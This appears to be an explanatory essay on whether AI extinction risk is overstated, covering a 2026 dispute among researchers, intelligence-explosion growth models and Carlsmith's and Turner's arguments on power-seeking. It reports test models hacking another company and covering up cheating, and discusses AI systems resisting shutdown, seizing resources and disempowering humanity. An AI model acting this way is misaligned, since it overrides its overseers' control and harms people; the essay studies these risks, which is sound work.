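# Are the existential risks of advanced AI overstated, and does the spread of AI capability create new dangers of weapons and war?

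## What the two claims say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Researchers have argued about it for decades. People who think the risk is overstated often also claim that the serious danger comes from people who use AI for war, weapons and attacks. The two claims often appear together, but a person can hold either without the other.

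### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked there for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, reprinted most of the thread he posted on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

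Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend), backed him within a day. In the post, quoted in CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

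Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and Hubinger called the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'*. Hubinger's 10% was his personal estimate, not Anthropic's, and covers the period to about 2036. Coxon reported a belief that extinction could come by 2030 but gave no probability. The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), combined the two claims into a more than 10% chance of extinction by the next football World Cup, which neither man had stated.

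Coxon's thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but that figure doesn't show whether his warning is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023, some from far more senior people, and thought this one spread because Americans had already turned against data centres. He also pointed out that repetition can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

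The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe, but doubted that those people know much about how the world works outside their technical field, including in war. His main objection was that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human. He had never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knew was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he found weak on this point.

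In his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Hiltzik argued that we should worry about people, because AI systems do nothing entirely by themselves and it is people who build them, switch off their safeguards and leave them running unattended. He drew on Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Vermeer regards forecasts of extinction as "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

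The argument continued through the autumn. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out his objections in writing. He disputed, among other things, that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in late November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, still unpersuaded.

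### The statement of May 2023

The worry about AI predates Coxon. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) traces it to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Politicians mostly encountered it in May 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

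Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed, but Marcus did not. Two months earlier, though, Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why anyone who believed in the risk would work on the technology at all.

The 2023 statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed it, but he told Shapira in an interview for *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that it was "very unlikely" that AI would decide to do away with people. These positions are consistent, since people often insure against unlikely events. Finding Hubinger's 10% absurdly high is therefore not in itself a reason to reject the statement.

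### How large the harm is, and how it comes about

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for harms of very different sizes. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Alexander helped write an extinction scenario, "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and drones then hunt down the survivors.

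Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). A permanent loss of control would be an existential disaster even if everyone survived.

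Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. Marcus described a possible case in the same 2023 AFP interview, in a part Briefly printed in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. In his scenario, someone uses AI to wreck financial markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the quarrel escalates into something like nuclear war. Asked in effect whether that would be extinction, he said he didn't know.

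Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. In one forecasting study that The Irish Times cites, participants gave a 2.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, and a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction. The first figure is more than five times the second, though newspapers call both outcomes doom. The shorthand "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, doesn't distinguish between them. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has given a figure of 10% to 20%, which Axios reported as the chance of human extinction and Lichtenberg as the chance of an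 AI-driven catastrophe.

Three technical terms come up often in discussions of these fears. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act. Business Today describes agents that browse the internet, run code, interact with other systems and make decisions over long periods without a person supervising every step. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

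Harms differ in cause as well as size. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in an environment it believed was isolated when they hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. Hiltzik objects that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack. That makes OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't change what the models did, and a system can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of extinction talk, finds little evidence that the models acted of their own volition, but still treats it as a cause for concern that they violated instructions and covered up cheating.

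Deliberate misuse occurs when a user wants to cause harm and the system does what the user wants. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons, as Broad and Metz reported in *AI could possibly end humanity*. This is the company's own account of efforts it stopped, so it shows at most that there were attempts.

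Authorised use of AI can also cause harm through error, where nobody intends the result and no system departs from its instructions. Hiltzik's example is the American bombing of a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. He writes that the military relied on AI to identify the school as a target. That claim needs better evidence than a newspaper column.

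The size of a harm is a separate matter from its cause. A misaligned agent may only steal some data, while a small group of people with a destructive enough weapon might in principle threaten everyone.

### Four positions

Whether the two claims are independent depends on how the second is worded. Hiltzik argues that people should worry about the humans, *not* the machines, which already includes the first claim. A more modest version is that the spread of AI capability adds serious new dangers of weapons, war and attacks, which leaves open whether a misaligned system might also kill everyone. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would be evidence for the modest version, but it wouldn't show whether Hubinger's estimate is too high. The modest version is more useful to test, and it allows four positions.

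Many people accept both claims. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" more than he fears AI killing humanity. The Breakthrough Journal writers have much the same fear about governments and criminals. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks that talk of extinction often lacks measurable evidence and that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Marcus also accepts both claims. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his prediction that AI will lead to deaths.

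Others accept only the second claim. They think that human use of AI is a serious danger and that the extinction warnings are not overstated. Anthropic seems to hold this view as a company. It tries to stop users from working towards biological weapons, and, according to press reports that Hiltzik relays, it warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its share sale. This is probably the most common view among people who work on AI safety, who tend to list weapons and loss of control together.

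Someone who accepts only the first claim thinks that AI will not cause human extinction and will not have much effect on war or terrorism. It is hard to find anyone who clearly holds this position. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx calls the extinction warnings sensationalist, but one can doubt those warnings without taking any view on weapons. Anyone who regards AI agents as overhyped office software ought to hold this position.

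The last position rejects both claims. It holds that the extinction warnings are right and that what people do with AI is minor by comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to this view. The "anyone" in their title means that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so the builder's intentions hardly matter. Even they do not fit it perfectly, because their thesis is compatible with criminals and armies doing harm with weaker systems first.

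### Four meanings of "overstated"

People who call the extinction warnings overstated do not all mean the same thing, and evidence for one meaning can be useless for another.

Some people who call the risks overstated mean that the estimated probability is too high. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told readers of The Irish Times that she thinks low figures such as 0.38% by 2100 are probably closer to the truth than high ones. She also thinks the forecasts vary so widely because forecasters are "clueless". That is an objection to giving any figure at all, and how much such figures are worth is a separate question.

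Some critics also object that any danger is far off. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz, "We are very far away." Marcus does not expect machines to try to take over any time soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. Brookings argued in July 2025 that there was plenty of time, partly because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That reason is less convincing now, since by September 2026 Axios was describing leaps in AI's ability to speed up AI research. The objection about timing applies to Hubinger's estimate, which has a ten-year limit, but not to the 2023 statement.

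The objection may instead be that the mechanism does not work. For a misaligned AI to kill everyone, AI would have to improve beyond human control, try to take power, and be able to reach and kill everybody, even the crews of submarines. Critics dispute different steps. Pinker disputes the first, questioning what superintelligence could even be, while Marcus grants it for the sake of argument and disputes the last. If any step fails, the route to extinction that depends on it fails too, and the probability of extinction has to come down. This objection is therefore the most consequential of the four and the one that most needs checking step by step.

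Finally, some critics object that the danger gets more attention than it warrants. Hiltzik thinks the warnings distract from harms AI companies are causing now, such as job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Marcus complains that a decade of doom talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. The companies' motives are a separate question from whether the warnings are true. The objection about attention could be sound even if Hubinger's estimate is right, and mistaken even if it is ten times too high, because a 1% chance of everyone dying might still deserve more effort than it gets. Brookings urged policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms without denying the danger, and called superintelligence extremely risky to build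 until someone makes progress on misalignment.

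## Whether AI will improve fast enough to outrun human control

People keep control of today's AI systems partly because companies have time to test each model and correct some of its faults before building the next one. Jacob Coxon, who warns about "self-improving superintelligence", expects this time to run out because AI systems will take over the research and pull far ahead of people within months. Fast progress would leave people less time to notice that something had gone wrong, though it wouldn't make an AI system hostile.

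### I. J. Good's argument

In 1965, Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In today's terms, AI would do AI research, better AI would speed up that research, and the gains would compound.

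Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine could be a better researcher than the last and still take longer to produce its successor, if the remaining improvements were hard enough to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, though they avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain why in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. By the loosest definition, it began years ago. The economists ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power.

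### When the gains compound

AI progress can speed up even as improvements get harder to find, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the AI research workforce. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a deliberately crude example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to make AI software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

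Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, r, which is how many times AI software capability doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the subject) doubles once. Doubling capability requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

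With r = 0.7, the factor is 2^(1/0.7 − 1), or about 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. With r = 1.3, the factor is 2^(1/1.3 − 1), or about 0.85, so each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last. The table includes these and two other values of r, on the assumption that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the next four doublings |
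|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | a month each |
| 1.3 | 1.70 times | 0.85 times | 26, 22, 19 and 16 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

At r = 1.3 the doubling times add up to about seven months, after which the formula gives infinite capability. The formula must therefore fail before then, and nobody knows how capable AI would be by that point. The row for 0.7 is less reassuring than it looks, because AI would still improve roughly thirtyfold in the first year, starting from systems that already matched human researchers. Eth and Davidson consider that broadly similar to the current yearly pace with new chips included.

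Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, spell out the assumptions behind this kind of calculation. The supply of chips stays fixed, which is conservative, AI replaces every human researcher, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. The last assumption matters a great deal here, because a company that stopped to check would still have some control. The simple formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the research done, although ten people working for a month rarely achieve as much as one person working for ten months. The fuller formula is 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where a lower p means that extra researchers get in each other's way more. The simple version sets p at 1. If p were a half, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last at r = 0.7 and 8% less time at r = 1.3, so progress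 would still slow down in the first case and speed up in the second. However, r can't stay constant for ever, because it has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that the chips can run.

The value of r is hard to measure. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of people publishing in each field. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson added a guess for improvements these estimates leave out and settled on 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden later adjusted for shortages of computing power, among other things, and arrived at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at about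 60%, and the chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into one at about 20%. They say they have little faith in the specific numbers, and they are right to be cautious, since a median of 1.2 is so close to 1 that a modest error in the data would be enough to reverse the result.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that its defenders haven't supported the growth assumptions it depends on. One of them is Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known modern form. Bostrom supposed that AI would become easier to improve as it grew more powerful. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad replies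 that fifty years of rapidly improving hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

Thorstad seems right about Bostrom's assumption, but the r calculation doesn't depend on it. At r = 1.3, every doubling takes 70% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns therefore don't refute the case for rapid improvement, though they are a reason to ask for measurements. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defense of that case against recent philosophical critics, devotes about half its length to empirical evidence.

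Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle to the explosion. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each responsible for half the cost. If AI makes one of them a million times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar case to show how AI progress could come in spurts, moving fast where AI is good at the work and then stalling on whatever it can't improve. The bottleneck might be human judgement about which ideas to pursue, or a shortage of good data.

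Computing power for experiments might also limit how fast AI improves. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI research needs that many experiments, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson answer that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Their answer works if small experiments are informative, but much less well if researchers can learn what they need only by training models nearly as large as frontier models. One attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive, so the dispute remains open.

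Training also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero quickly enough. This makes a literal explosion much less likely than the simple formula implies, but it does not make AI safe, as the paper points out. A company that trained a vastly better system every three months would never reach infinity, but it would still move too fast for any regulator to keep up.

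### How strong the feedback is now

The r calculation applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is today, while AI does only part of it. They multiply three quantities, and progress feeds itself if the product is above 1. The first is r, the return on research effort, which they set at 1. The second is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient, which they set at 6.5. The third, and least certain, is how much a more capable AI adds to research.

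They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. With the other two values fixed, progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points lower than the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff who answered a 2026 survey said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6.

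The economists think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true product even lower. Other errors could push the result the other way. The economists assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the benefit of each extra point is rising, as they believe, the most recent points are worth more than the average. "Not yet" is the best reading of this calculation, but it is uncertain. The two authors who wrote for METR call the estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

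### The search for signs of an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper still under review at the time, El Louadi (2025) looked for past cases of the explosion Good described and found "exactly zero instances". He found that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after a cycle or two, and that humans had devised every major advance in AI design since 2023. Spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while yearly gains on a well-known test had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

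Two pieces of his evidence are weak. The test is a multiple-choice exam with a maximum score of 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that score. His chart shows smooth progress with no turning point, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, not from what models achieved. The formula he used already assumes a smooth relationship, so the line could not have shown self-improvement even if there had been any.

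His main finding still holds in 2026, as nobody has shown an AI system improving itself openly and indefinitely without people. But he also classed recursive self-improvement as unobserved and without current impact, which now looks outdated, at least if the term covers partial feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 and 2026 had agents writing whole files. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people supervised the work.

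Even taken at face value, 26% is far from the full automation that the r calculation assumes. If it meant 26% of working time, and Claude did that part instantly, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. The claimed growth over six months is more striking than the 26% itself.

Outside tests have given less favourable results. METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have made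 training about 4% faster, but the models made only small contributions. They started from code that people had already optimised heavily, but an intelligence explosion would require AI to find further improvements after the easy ones have gone.

Progress on general measures of capability sped up. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The series therefore can't show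 whether progress sped up or slowed after that.

Epoch AI found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. El Louadi's claim that there was no acceleration was therefore already doubtful at the time. But in data up to September 2026, the pace since late 2024 was about 14 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch AI had measured earlier. If gains were compounding, one would expect the pace to keep increasing, but it increased once and then held steady.

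That is evidence, though not strong, against an explosion being under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that gains can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible. It also shows that progress can be fast without this amplification, so fast progress alone wouldn't prove that an explosion is under way.

### Adoption and testing in the real world

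The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an objection that would hold even if r were well above 1. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. They argue that even arbitrarily fast progress in methods would change the world only as quickly as organisations could adapt. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

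Real-world testing is slow too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human player in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limits wherever AI must learn by experimenting on people or institutions, as in medicine or economic policy.

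This still looks right for the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But an intelligence explosion would need adoption only inside the companies that build AI, where it has been quick. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could accelerate in this way while abilities that matter elsewhere lag behind.

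Narayanan and Kapoor allow that self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, and the evidence so far fits that. They can accept this possibility because they believe that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. That belief is harder to hold after July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. One hack is very far from a catastrophe, but it did real damage before anyone had adopted the models. Their essay also leaves out military AI, so it offers no reassurance about weapons.

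Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but that prediction already looks shaky. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't quite refute them.

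The argument that real-world testing limits AI progress has held up better. An AI that excelled at writing algorithms would still have to find out how a drug works in patients or how a government reacts to a threat, and it would have to wait for many of those results. Part of the delay is physical and would slow any system. The rest, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, exists because people refuse to allow reckless experiments, and it protects people only while they can enforce that refusal.

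## Whether advanced AI would try to take power

A system that far outperformed people would not threaten them if it did only what they wanted. The argument for extinction therefore needs a reason to expect that some advanced systems would seek power over people. Joe Carlsmith gives one of the most careful arguments for expecting this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He does not treat an intelligence explosion as essential, so doubts about rapid self-improvement weaken his argument less than Good's.

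### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. The short labels used here come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which criticizes the argument.

1. **Possibility.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.
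2. **Incentives.** Companies and governments have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever situation they met, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and with large effects. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
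5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith argues for existential risk, and concluding that humanity would go extinct requires a further step. He also gives each premise a probability, but readers can assess the reasoning without the numbers.

A critic could dispute any of the six premises. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would reject even the last, because they deny that a future without people would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself disputes an idea that supports both the premise about alignment difficulty and the one about power-seeking.

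### Power as a means to other goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Carlsmith explains why it matters with the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The system is misaligned and might do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped engineers from taking the grid away from it.

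Carlsmith expects a capable planner with flawed objectives to seek power by default, because power is useful for almost any objective. Following Bostrom, he lists five means that would help with most goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. None of them requires a survival instinct. A system would have reason to stay in operation, for example, simply because it can't finish its job if people switch it off first.

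Even simple AI systems have learned to grab resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first. Carlsmith acknowledges that it's unclear how much planning this involved, and that the researchers seem to have been looking for tool use. The experiment also doesn't show that agents would grab resources against their designers' efforts to prevent it.

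Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, so it could be false of the systems people build. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power. But such a system would have to plan well and understand what power could do for it, yet consistently ignore that fact. He suspects this combination would be hard to get right.

### How much power an agent would pursue

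Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

He accepts that power is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals, so knowing that something would help with one of them doesn't tell us what they will do. It also matters how far they would go to get money or power. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity.

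Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment. If many AI systems sought power because it was useful, but only took some extra computing power without permission and then stopped, people would still be in charge and Carlsmith's fifth premise would be false. Leonard Dung defends an argument of this kind, as do Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Thorstad points out that they define instrumental convergence only as a claim about what is useful. They therefore need a separate argument for how far an AI would go in seeking power.

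Thorstad asks for slightly more than Carlsmith's argument needs, because his version of the claim is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* deployed systems. If companies deploy enormous numbers of AI systems, even a rare fault might cause serious harm, unless the other systems help people contain it.

Carlsmith had already answered a related objection, that many humans don't especially want power. Most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort isn't worth it to them, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People seek more power when it is easier to get, and a very capable AI might gain, with little effort, power that no person could.

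This reply explains only some human restraint. Crossing the street harms nobody, and Thorstad refuses to rob the bank even assuming it would have no downside for him. Carlsmith accepts that ethics is one thing that holds people back. Whether an AI would show similar restraint depends on its values, which greater capability doesn't determine.

### A theorem about power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to consider every set of values an AI might have, rather than guess which it would have. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always follows the best possible plan for collecting rewards.

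A simplified version of their example has four end states, and the agent remains forever in whichever one it reaches. Shutdown leads to S. If the agent stays on, it can choose A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, one to each state, and the agent's best choice is always the state with a reward of 4. That state is S in six of the assignments and A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is best in three quarters of them.

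The proof works by swapping rewards. In any ordering where shutdown is best, exchanging the reward on S with the reward on A makes staying on best. Each ordering where shutdown is best therefore has a partner where staying on is best, so staying on must be best in at least half of all orderings. Exchanging S with B or C gives two more partners, which raises the share to three quarters. Turner and colleagues proved the result for half, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened it to at least three quarters for their example. The share grows with the number of alternatives. With 99 other end states, staying on would be best in 99% of orderings.

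They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions (ways of assigning rewards to states). In symbols:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can go straight to A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

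Turner and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorem covers perfect planners that can see the whole state of their environment, and even for them, seeking power isn't always the best plan. In one of the paper's examples, the route that gives the agent more power is best only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect planners to systems that learn.

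### Why the theorem does not predict what trained systems do

Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as taking over. Resisting shutdown would make an AI harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but that doesn't explain why it would try. The technical definition of power doesn't explain this either, because it means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

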